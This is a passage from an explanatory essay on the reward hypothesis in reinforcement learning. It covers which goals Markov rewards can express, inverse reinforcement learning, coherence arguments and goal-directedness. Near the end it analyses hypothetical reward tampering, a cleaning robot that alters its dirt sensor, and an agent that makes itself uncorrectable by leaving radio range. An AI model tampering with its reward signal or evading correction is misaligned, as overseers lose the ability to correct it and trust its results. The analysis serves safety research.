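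Designers can also write a task in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and have software convert it into rewards. A typical specification is "reach the middle room, then reach the goal, and never enter the unsafe area". But a correct specification can be too vague to learn from. In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) give an example with nine rooms, where the region counted as "the middle" contains a trap. An agent that enters the trap has completed the first part of the task but can never complete the second. Their software, AutoSpec, examines failed attempts and narrows the region to exclude the trap. They prove that any behaviour that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original.

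With these tools, adding memory becomes a practical way to write many goals that depend on the past as rewards. The tools don't help when a goal breaks the other axioms, because the problem there isn't a lack of memory.

### Avoiding risk

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, examines three kinds of goals that matter in practice, including avoiding risk. Suppose one policy reliably earns 5, while another has an even chance of earning 11 or nothing. The second has the higher average, 5.5, so an ordinary agent chooses it, but a cautious designer might prefer the reliable 5.

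For a single choice, the designer can replace each payoff with its square root. The safe policy is then worth 2.24 and the risky one 0.5 × 3.32 = 1.66. But when rewards build up over many steps, the square root of the total is not the sum of the square roots. Rewards of 4 and 9 add up to 13, whose square root is about 3.6, while their square roots add up to 5.

Skalse and Abate prove that no other Markov reward solves this when the discount is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory the same way, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. Rescaling and shifting don't affect choices between gambles, so the agent would still choose the option that averages 5.5.

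The proof uses endless trajectories with only two kinds of step. At a discount of 0.5, the steps have weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on. Choosing which steps are of the first kind can give that kind any share of the total weight, just as any fraction can be written in binary. The possible returns therefore cover the whole range between the two extremes. Two reward functions that produce the same ties across all such ranges must be the same except for scale and shift. Below 0.5, the first step outweighs all the later ones combined, so the returns have gaps and the proof no longer works, though the result might still hold. This exception hardly matters because designers typically use discounts of 0.9 or more.

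The theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, but a particular environment may allow far fewer. If the agent can never return to an earlier state, a designer who knows the environment well can build caution into the rewards, though those rewards might produce different behaviour in another environment.

Bowling and colleagues reply that this kind of caution also breaks only the fifth axiom. In their example, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If its goal strongly penalises variation in the total, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if it remembers the first reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* cites 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that gives agents this sort of memory and can express goals such as keeping a total within a range.

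Other attitudes to risk also violate independence, and adding memory does not fix the problem. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option. Under independence, removing something that both options share should not reverse the preference. No utility function fits both choices, even one that scores entire histories.

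### Several objectives at once

An autonomous taxi should be safe, punctual and economical, so a rule for ranking its policies might combine a separate reward for each aim. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can produce the same ranking as such a rule only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum, such as 5 × safety + 2 × punctuality + 1 × economy.

The proof again describes each policy by its visit counts. The total for each objective and the return from any single reward are linear functions of these counts. If the combining rule depends only on the objectives' totals, two policies with the same totals must have the same return. The return therefore can't change unless at least one total changes, and a linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of the totals. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining the preferences of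 individuals into those of a group.

Except in trivial cases, this excludes many natural rules, such as putting safety strictly first and using punctuality only to break ties, or judging a policy by its worst objective. Suppose an agent can give one point at each step to either of two people, and aims to make the smaller total as large as possible. The right choice depends on who is behind, but a Markov reward cannot depend on that unless the state records it.

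A designer can often approximate strict priority with large weights. If punctuality adds between 0 and 10 points and safety has a weight of 1,000, any difference in safety above 0.01 outweighs everything punctuality could add. The theorem is about reproducing the ranking exactly, but the approximation may be good enough if the designer knows how large each total can get.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley raise practical objections to a single reward, in response to Silver and colleagues' claim that maximising one can produce intelligence. The example of an agent that founds a company to collect pebbles reminded them of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a machine causes a disaster by pursuing one simple objective without limit. They argue that safe AI needs separate objectives for safety, law and social norms.

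Their first objection is that a weighted sum of objectives can miss the best compromise. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5 and the balanced one scores 4, so no choice of weights makes the balanced policy the best. Tossing a coin to choose between the extremes would average (5, 5), but the agent would still score 0 on one objective in every run.

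Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated formula can combine the objectives into one reward. But if the formula depends on whether a total reaches a threshold by the end, someone has to track the totals outside the agent and give the reward only when the task is over. Also, when people's priorities change, an agent trained on a single combined reward has to learn a new policy. An agent that has learned to predict each objective separately can apply the new priorities to what it already knows.

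According to the same post, Sutton said in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Vamplew and colleagues' preferred agent also turns its objectives into one number before it acts, but it does so internally, after learning about each objective. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it sounds. Their case for separate rewards is mostly about learning and flexibility, and it would still apply if every goal could be written as a single reward. They admit that their approach needs more computation and is less developed.

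### A limit on an average

Many engineering goals limit one quantity instead of giving it a weight against others, such as producing as much as possible while keeping average emissions below a set level. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, raised these goals as a challenge to Sutton's thesis. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate the independence and continuity axioms.

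A simplified version of their example has two quantities, x and y. The goal is to make the average of x as large as possible while keeping the average of y at least 0. Any option that meets this limit is better than any option that doesn't.

| Option | Average x | Average y | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 3 | −1 | No |
| C | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
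| Half B, half C | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |

A is better than B because B does not meet the limit. But if we mix each of them with C by a coin toss, both mixtures meet the limit, and the one containing B is better because it has the larger x. Mixing both options with C has reversed the preference, which the independence axiom rules out.

The same options violate continuity. Because A is better than C and C is better than B, continuity requires some gamble between A and B to be exactly as good as C. But any chance of B, however small, pulls the average of y below 0 and makes the gamble worse than C, while a gamble with no chance of B is just A, which is better than C.

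A defender of the independence axiom can argue that the goal should give way, because the designer would not want to follow the plan through after the coin toss. Suppose the designer has chosen the mixture of B and C, and the coin selects B. The agent must now carry out an option that the designer considers worse than A, so the designer will want to switch to A.

A critic can reply that the limit applies to the plan as a whole. Let x be a factory's daily output and y the amount by which its emissions stay below a legal average. A factory that runs B on half the days of the year and C on the others complies with the law. The defender can answer that if the law concerns the whole year, the designer should compare whole years instead of single days. The designer can then give every year over the limit a very low utility and rank the other years by output. These preferences satisfy independence,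 and the agent needs only to remember its emissions so far.

This solution doesn't work for a limit on a probability, such as a rule that the chance of a crash must stay below 1%. Any single history either contains a crash or doesn't, so no history breaks the rule by itself. The designer has to give up independence or replace the limit with a penalty for each crash. The penalty is more consistent, because the limit lets an agent take more risk in some cases if it has been very careful in others. But to set the penalty, the designer has to decide how much extra output would justify a crash, and inspectors can check a limit without settling that. Giving up independence therefore seems defensible when the limit is a rule the designer has to obey, but less so when it is only a substitute for working out how bad a crash would be.

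A weighted reward cannot fully reproduce the limit. In the table, the best plan that meets the limit is half B and half C. A reward makes this mixture optimal only if it gives B and C the same value. For example, x + 1.5y gives A a value of 1 and gives B and C a value of 1.5 each. But then B alone is also optimal, although it misses the limit. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon) makes the general point that some goals with limits require random behaviour, whereas a single reward always has at least one optimal policy that isn't random. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a wider class of goals, which includes these limits and some forms of imitation, cannot be written as a reward that stays the same over time.

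Limits on the returns from several rewards can also express tasks that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) returns to the task of taking a different action in each state. Action 1 earns nothing, while action 2 earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second. A policy is acceptable if its return is at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second. At a discount of 0.9, always taking action 1 gives (0, 0), which is too low on the first reward. Always taking action 2 gives (10, −10), which is too low on the second. The two policies that take a different action in each state give roughly (5, −5) and meet both limits.

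Miura proves that this method works for any sorting of non-random policies into acceptable and unacceptable, as long as no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. It works because no mixture of other policies can reproduce the visit counts of a non-random policy, so each unacceptable policy can be excluded by a reward and a threshold that every acceptable policy meets. In the worst case, the designer needs as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. The method also doesn't rank the unacceptable policies by how bad they are. Miura notes that such tasks can violate the independence axiom, so the method gains its extra expressive power by giving up that axiom.

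### Values without a common scale

The completeness axiom requires an agent to prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* questions whether this is always appropriate, citing the philosopher Ruth Chang on values that may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice. It also questions whether a single scale could measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

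A reward function cannot represent two options that a person can't compare, because any two numbers are either equal or in a definite order. Giving the options equal rewards doesn't solve this. If a walk and a breakfast were exactly equal, the person would prefer a slightly better breakfast to the walk, but someone who can't compare them will often still have no preference after the improvement.

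Hamidi and Deacon extend the criticism to living things. They argue that evolution has no single scale of success, because organisms in different niches don't compete for one top position. Grass, for example, is neither better nor worse than grasshoppers. They also argue that drives such as hunger and temperature control keep an animal within limits, because straying too far outside them is fatal. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a fixed limit has the kind of goal that can violate the independence axiom.

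The point about evolution is a weak objection to the reward hypothesis. Evolution has no preferences, so the fact that it doesn't rank grass and grasshoppers doesn't show that anyone's goal is incomplete. The point about drives is better, but it depends on the limit being on an average or a probability. If death has a very low utility, an animal can avoid it without breaking any axiom. Hamidi and Deacon accept that having many drives is not a problem in itself, since a fixed formula can combine them into one number.

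Incomparable values are a more serious problem for designers. A machine has to act when two such values conflict, so a designer who writes a reward has to rank them in advance. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* recommends that designers learn what the five axioms require and remain open to other ways of describing goals, but it does not recommend abandoning rewards. One alternative would be a machine that asks a person whenever its instructions don't settle a choice, which would make its incomplete preferences useful.

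### What the agent could have done

The instruction "You should always be able to return to the start" requires an agent to keep a way back open, but not to go back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. They define a modal reward as one that can depend on how the environment works, in addition to the current state and action.

They prove that in any single, known environment, an ordinary reward can replace a modal one. The designer lists the states from which the agent could not get back and penalises entering them. But no ordinary reward works in all environments, unless the task never depended on what was possible. Suppose the door that locks behind the robot is on room B in one building and on room C in another. A penalty for entering B is right in the first building and wrong in the second. The proof follows almost directly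 from the definitions. In a related result, Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward suits them all.

The result matters because engineers use reinforcement learning largely for environments they don't fully understand, and listing every trap in advance would mean doing much of the agent's work for it. A modal instruction is also safer when the agent is trained in an imperfect simulation. Learning to avoid places from which it could quickly reach danger gives the agent some margin for error, which it would lack if it learned only to avoid the danger itself.

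Modal goals fall outside the theorem without breaking any of the five axioms, because Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences between histories. Two histories can be identical in everything observed, even though the agent could have returned to the start in only one of them. The usual reply, that a designer could add "can return to the start" to the state, applies only in part, because someone or something still has to work out whether it is true. Linear temporal logic, which designers commonly use for specifications, can't express these goals either, because its statements concern only what actually occurs. Computation tree logic, a related language, can describe what is possible.

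Keeping an agent correctable is also a modal goal, because it requires that people could correct the agent if they wanted to, whether or not they ever do. A reward for accepting corrections applies only when someone makes one. A penalty for disabling the off switch covers only the methods its designers thought of. An agent in a new environment might make itself impossible to correct in some other way, perhaps by moving out of radio range. If nobody wanted to correct it at the time, it would receive the same rewards as if it had stayed within range.

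Skalse and Abate outline, but haven't tested, a way to train agents on modal tasks. While learning its main task, the agent would learn to estimate how well it could do certain other tasks, such as returning to the start. Its reward would depend on those estimates, and it would earn nothing for entering a state it couldn't return from. They note that this method probably doesn't cover the instruction never to enter a state where the agent couldn't receive feedback, because that instruction only makes sense if someone else is there to give feedback.

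## The case that the rewriting is always possible and says little

Critics look for goals that have no matching reward, and defenders reply by adding memory to the state or by tightening the definition of a goal. A deflationary view holds that this search matters less than both sides think. If a reward only has to make the right behaviour score highest (the optimality sense), then every definite behaviour has a matching reward, including behaviour that serves no purpose. We would then learn nothing about what a system wants, or whether it wants anything, from the fact that it maximises some reward.

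### A robot that only turns left

Suppose a wiring fault makes a wheeled robot turn left on the spot, whatever its camera shows. We can define a reward that gives 1 whenever an action matches the robot's policy and 0 otherwise, which here means 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right or driving forward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's return is 10, and any policy that ever does something else gets less. The robot is therefore a perfect reward maximiser whose goal is to turn left.

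Like the similar construction for Alice's task, this recipe works for any definite policy, because it builds the reward from the behaviour that the reward is supposed to explain. If the policy depends on the past, the reward can too.

Giving a reward of 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other can fail if the policy tells the robot to switch itself off. Obeying earns 1 and then nothing, while disobeying once and behaving correctly ever after earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9, so the robot would score more by staying on. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* avoids this problem by giving 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other, so that obeying always scores 0, the highest possible total.

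This doesn't contradict the proofs that some tasks have no Markov reward, because those proofs concern rankings of policies or sets of policies that must all be optimal together. But the recipe only works for policies that choose a definite action in each situation. In an example from the same paper, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, since always playing rock would have to be optimal too.

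### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The construction is a problem for anyone who wants to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this task in their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and looks for the reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best behaviour. Engineers might use IRL to teach a machine a skill from demonstrations, and scientists might use it to find out what an animal is optimising.

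Ng and Russell first described every reward that fits a given policy. Suppose the reward depends only on the current state, and let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and P_a the same table for an agent that takes action a. The value of each state under the policy is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

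V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the next step. The agent gets the current state's reward whatever it does next, so that reward cancels out of the comparison between actions. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its own action leads to states at least as valuable on average as any other action does. In symbols, P_πV ≥ P_aV for every a. Substituting for V gives

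(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a.

A reward makes the policy optimal if and only if it satisfies this inequality. A reward of 0 everywhere always satisfies it, because both sides are then 0, and it makes every policy optimal. *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, has students find an "obvious" reward that satisfies the inequality, then covers extra criteria for choosing among the rewards that do.

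A two-state example shows how little the inequality restricts the reward. A robot can be in room A or room B, and at each step it can stay or switch rooms. We observe it leave A at once and then stay in B forever. With a discount of 0.9, B is worth 10 times its own reward, and A is worth its own reward plus 9 times B's. The robot's choices are optimal if B is worth at least as much as A, which is true exactly when the reward in B is at least as high as the reward in A.

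| Reward in A | Reward in B | Natural reading | Value of staying in B | If offered an exit worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | It likes B | 10 | Stays |
| −1 | 0 | It only wants to avoid A | 0 | Indifferent |
| −2 | −1 | It dislikes both rooms, but A more | −10 | Leaves |
| 5 | 5 | It likes both rooms equally | 50 | Stays |
| 0 | 0 | It doesn't care about anything | 0 | Indifferent |

All five rewards fit the robot's behaviour perfectly, but they imply different behaviour if someone opened a door to the outside. Early IRL methods broke such ties by choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives −1 for A and 1 for B. This convention is sensible, but the researcher has to supply it because it can't be inferred from the robot's behaviour.

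Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe two kinds of ambiguity identified in earlier work. One is the harmless freedom to rescale the rewards or, if they never stop, to add a constant to all of them. The exit in the table matters because the robot stops receiving the constant once it leaves. The other kind comes from observing the agent in too few situations. Suppose there is a third room, C, next to both of the others, and the robot never enters it. We learn only that C is no better than B. To find out whether the robot prefers A or C, someone has to lock B and watch where it goes. Observing optimal behaviour under every possible arrangement of the environment would remove this ambiguity, but few researchers can do that.

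### Different numbers with the same meaning

Some rewards look quite different and still agree about every policy. Engineers often add small intermediate rewards to help an agent learn, a practice called reward shaping. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell worked out when this is safe. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the designer then adds

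γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Over a whole run, the added terms are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + ...

Each positive term cancels the negative term after it, leaving only −Φ(s₀). That term depends only on the agent's starting state, so the shaped reward ranks all policies from that state exactly as the original reward did.

In the two-room example, suppose the reward is 1 for each step that starts in B, and the potential is 0 in A and 10 in B.

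| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B to B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B to A | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Starting from A, moving to B and staying there is worth 9 under both rewards, and moving back and forth forever is worth about 4.7 under both. The original reward seems to describe a robot that enjoys being in B, while the new one seems to describe a robot that enjoys arriving, hates leaving, and gets nothing from being there. No observation of the robot in these rooms could favour one reading over the other.

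The penalty for leaving B is essential. If the designer gave a reward of 9 for each arrival and nothing for the other moves, moving back and forth would be worth about 47, compared with 9 for settling in B. *The syntax and semantics of goals* gives the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and sets an intermediate goal of beating the previous day's time. Unless the runner also loses reward for getting slower, the best plan is to improve, get slower and improve again.

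If reward numbers get their meaning from the preferences they represent, as the paper argues, then shaping changes the numbers but not what they mean. It is like changing "Rex chased the neighbour's cat" to "The neighbour's cat was chased by Rex", which describes the same event.

On this account, asking whether the robot "really" gets 1 for being in B or 9 for arriving is like asking whether the chase was really active or passive. That answers the question well, but we still can't infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Watching it follow one policy reveals at most which policy it ranks first. The rest of the ranking, which gives the reward most of its meaning, remains unknown.

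An agent that makes mistakes in a known pattern reveals more about its reward. Many IRL methods assume that the agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If the robot in room A moves to B nine times as often as it stays, these methods would infer that moving is better by ln 9, or about 2.2. But shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between them don't change. Even knowing exactly how often the robot takes each action would not distinguish the two rewards in the table.

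### The wrong goal, pursued badly

These results assume that the agent is optimal, or nearly so. People are neither, and their mistakes are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. They ask whether an observer who knows the agent's entire policy can work out both the reward function and the planner.

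Consider a chess player who wins most games but regularly overlooks attacks by knights. At least five explanations fit every move.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Winning is good | Searches for the best moves, but overlooks knights |
| Winning is bad | Searches for the worst moves by its own reward, but overlooks knights |
| 1 for each move the player would in fact make | Takes the highest immediate reward |
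| −1 for each move the player would in fact make | Takes the lowest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | Makes these moves whatever the reward is |

The second row is the negated twin of the first. If p is a planner and R is a reward, define −p as the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

The two minus signs cancel, so the twin makes the same moves as the original. The player may want to win but blunder when knights attack, or want to lose but be so bad at it that only the blunders serve that goal. Further observation can't show which explanation is right, because the twin agrees with the original in every new position and environment.

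The third row is the left-turning robot's reward again. The last row is the most extreme case, because a planner that ignores its reward is compatible with any reward. An observer who makes no assumptions about the planner therefore learns nothing about what the player wants. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards. For any policy a would-be helper might follow, there is some possible reward on which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall, and observing behaviour doesn't rule that reward out.

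When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward generates the policy, so the shortest program for a pair that fits can be only slightly shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The last three rows of the table come close to this limit, because each consists of the policy and a few extra instructions such as "give a reward of 1 for this move". They are therefore among the simplest explanations available. The negated twin needs only two more minus signs than the sensible explanation, so simplicity can't separate those two either.

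The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how far the player departs from good play in each position, and the policy alone doesn't supply that information. For humans, this could be a lot of information. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values has to specify how much of each price was due to bias. People from different cultures disagree about such questions, and even the same person answers them differently on different days.

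The result about the twin is the more secure part of this argument, because it needs only a programming language in which negation is short. The claim that sensible explanations are complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support mostly with qualitative arguments. They also note that program length depends on the language, and that one could invent a language in which the true explanation takes a single symbol. But inventing that language would require already knowing the true explanation.

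People can guess one another's goals, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. A machine would need some of the same assumptions to learn human values. It would also have a harder task than an engineer studying a machine, who can inspect the planner directly instead of inferring it from behaviour.

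### Does rationality imply a goal?

Writers on AI risk have often argued that a superintelligent system should look like a utility maximiser, and that utility maximisers pursue their goals relentlessly. They point out that agents with inconsistent preferences can lose money. For example, an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it will have its original fruit and three fewer pennies. A very intelligent agent should therefore avoid such preferences. Consistent preferences over gambles amount to maximising expected utility, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

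In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the last step. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out Shah's argument before replying to it:

1. Any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function, such as the one that gives 1 to whatever the agent in fact does.
2. So the claim that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't restrict what it might do.
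3. Some behaviour, such as twitching on the ground, isn't directed at a goal in the ordinary sense.
4. So maximising expected utility doesn't imply having a goal in that sense, and can't by itself imply danger.

The first step depends on what the utility function can take as input. If utility depended only on the fruit and money that the agent holds, paying to go round in a circle would be a mistake. But if it can depend on the whole history, an agent may like going round in circles. In Grace's example, a traveller pays to fly to Paris and back and ends up in the same place with less money, but nobody thinks this is irrational.

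*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises an earlier step, the claim that an agent will lose money if it breaks the axioms. Unlike the link between the axioms and expected utility, this claim is not a theorem. It relies on substantive assumptions about how the agent would choose, and according to the post, one of those used in the argument for completeness is probably false.

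Grace accepts that any behaviour could be consistent in principle, but thinks Shah's conclusion is too strong. Even if an outsider can find a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, the agent may be inconsistent by its own standards. Suppose an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership with fewer hours than the $5 one. Some strange utility function favours this sequence. But if the program has separate preferences for saving money and for better memberships, and weighs them differently each time, then the program, its makers and its users all have a reason to change how it chooses.

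Grace uses two parked cars to show how systems that behave identically now may differ later. The couple in one car are happy where they are, while the couple in the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple settle the argument. Similarly, a system with conflicting preferences is under pressure to resolve them. Grace guesses that the result will usually be a less wasteful version of what the system already pursued, and is unlikely to be an elaborate desire to twitch.

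This reply supports a claim about probabilities, and Grace concedes two limits. The pressure towards consistency can't be overwhelming, since humans still choose inconsistently in Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. And if a system has nothing like preferences to begin with, there is nothing to make consistent. The second concession preserves most of Shah's point. Pressure towards consistency may make an existing goal more coherent, but something else about the system, such as how people built or trained it, has to explain why it has a goal at all.

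### When a reward description has content

A description that fits everything can become informative if it must meet further conditions. The left-turning robot's reward is uninformative because it only copies the policy. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply to Shah, accepts the argument as technically sound but proposes a test based on length, under which a system counts as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it using a goal is shorter than the shortest one that predicts it without a goal.

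For example, suppose a robot moves around a building with 1,000 rooms and has four possible moves in each. Listing its policy move by move takes 2 bits per room, or 2,000 bits. A reward that copies the policy must contain the same list, so it is no shorter. But if the robot always takes the shortest route to its charger, its behaviour can be described by the charger's room, which takes about 10 bits, and a standard route-finding program. The same program works for any destination and any building.

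This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which addresses a different question. They show that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its negation, or identify the values behind systematic errors. The length test only checks whether some goal makes the behaviour shorter to describe. A robot that reaches its charger from every room passes this test. It could also be described as having the goal of avoiding chargers and choosing the actions that serve that goal worst, but that description still uses a goal.

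Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a probability calculation. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism, as we do with planets, and by its beliefs and goals, as we do with animals. They call a system a device when they describe it directly by its output for each input, and an agent when they describe it by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. They illustrate the method with an object moving through a small grid.

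A simplified version of the 1,000-room building example shows how evidence builds up. Suppose that under the device hypothesis, each room's move is equally likely to be any of the four. Under the agent hypothesis, the destination is equally likely to be any room, and there is always a single best move. The robot then makes five moves in different rooms, all towards the charger. The probability of these moves is 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, under the device hypothesis. Under the agent hypothesis it is at least 1 in 1,000, because the charger might be the destination, so the evidence is roughly balanced. After ten such moves, the probability is about 1 in a million under the device hypothesis and still at least 1 in 1,000 under the agent hypothesis. If both hypotheses started out equally likely, the agent hypothesis is now about 1,000 times more probable.

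The left-turning robot would get the opposite result, as long as the devices include simple ones such as "always make the same move". That device predicts the robot's behaviour perfectly, while no destination explains why it turns on the spot. The result depends on which devices and goals the observer considers and how likely the observer thought each was at the start, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative.

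*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than a choice between two hypotheses. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, depends on how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues some utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. The prediction is as noncommittal as possible about whatever the utility function leaves open. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the measure, and it is zero for variables that the system can't influence.

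The paper acknowledges that any such measure has to exclude the utility function that copies the policy, and it lets researchers do this by restricting utility to variables that don't include the system's own actions. Suppose the faulty robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward. If utility could depend on actions, "left is good" would predict each turn with certainty, whereas a random guess would give it a probability of 1/3. That is a gain of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If utility can depend only on the robot's position, the best available goal over a single step is "stay here", which rules out driving forward but can't favour left over right. It gives the actual turn a probability of 1/2, a gain of about 0.58 bits. This remaining gain is reasonable, because the robot does stay where it is.

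The choice of variables still matters. If utility could also depend on which way the robot faces, a goal of facing west would perfectly predict a left turn from north. The measure therefore shows how well goals about the chosen variables explain the behaviour, and researchers have to justify that choice. The paper tested its algorithms only in small experiments. It suggests applying the measure to the internal states of neural networks, which would provide evidence that behaviour alone can't.

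Prediction in new situations is another test, and psychologists used it on animals long before this debate. *The syntax and semantics of goals* describes experiments in which a rat learns where to find water in a maze and the experimenters then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, this is evidence that it had a goal, and if it keeps going there, it may only have had a habit. A reward for reaching water predicts that the rat will stop going to the old place. A reward copied from the rat's old route predicts that it will keep following the route, and it predicts nothing in a new maze until someone has watched the rat there.

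Copied rewards also combine badly. In another of the paper's examples, a rat might want a large cheese and a blue one, or the same large cheese and a pink one. Adding a reward for each cheese gives the goal of collecting all three, and a rat pursuing that goal would plan a new route. If the rewards are instead copied from the two original routes, their sum only favours moves on one route or the other, whether or not those moves lead to all three cheeses.

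### Being described by a reward and seeking one

Describing a system with a reward function doesn't make it a reward-seeker, meaning a system whose behaviour follows what it believes will be rewarded. The left-turning robot maximises its reward perfectly, but that reward exists only in an observer's description. The robot doesn't receive it, predict it or use it to compare actions. If someone put a delusion box in front of the robot, it would still turn left. Ring and Orseau's argument that a reward maximiser will use the box applies to an agent that calculates the expected reward of using it, and a system can fit a reward function without making that calculation.

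A system therefore doesn't have the dangers of reward-seeking merely because a reward function fits its behaviour. This is true of informative rewards as well as empty ones that copy a policy. A reward of 1 at the charger describes a robot that goes to its charger well, and lets us predict what the robot will do when someone blocks a corridor. But it doesn't follow that the robot would rather tamper with a charging sensor than charge. To predict that, we would need evidence that the robot's choices depend on the sensor's reading and not on the charger.

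The same gap means that a harmless description does not guarantee safety. As long as nothing can tamper with the sensor, "1 for a win" fits both a chess program that aims to win and one that aims to maximise the number its sensor reports. To tell them apart before the second one can tamper with the sensor, an engineer would have to examine how each program chooses its moves.

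## Whether a goal survives being sent to an agent as a reward signal

The theorems that match goals with rewards supply a reward function, but an engineer still has to compute the reward and send it to an agent. An agent that maximises the number it receives pursues the goal only while it can't alter that number.

### A robot that can alter its dirt sensor

Suppose a cleaning robot enters a dirty patch of floor at each step, and its reward is the share of the dirt that its sensor reports it has removed. The robot removes 80%, so it earns 0.8 a step. It can also spend one step, in which it cleans nothing, altering the sensor to report 100% from then on. Over n steps, honest cleaning earns 0.8n and altering the sensor earns n − 1. Altering pays when

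n − 1 > 0.8n,

which means when n is more than 5.

A second robot has the same goal and abilities, but scores its plans using its own model of the dirt, counting the share it believes it will really remove at each step. Altering the sensor removes no dirt, so the best it can do afterwards is go back to cleaning, for a total of 0.8(n − 1).

| Steps left | Reward for cleaning | Reward for altering the sensor | Dirt really removed by altering, then cleaning |
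|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 79.2 |

The second robot applies Hibbard's model-based utility to floor cleaning. For this robot, altering the sensor is always at least 0.8 worse than cleaning, however far ahead it plans. The difference may be larger if it needs the sensor to find dirt.

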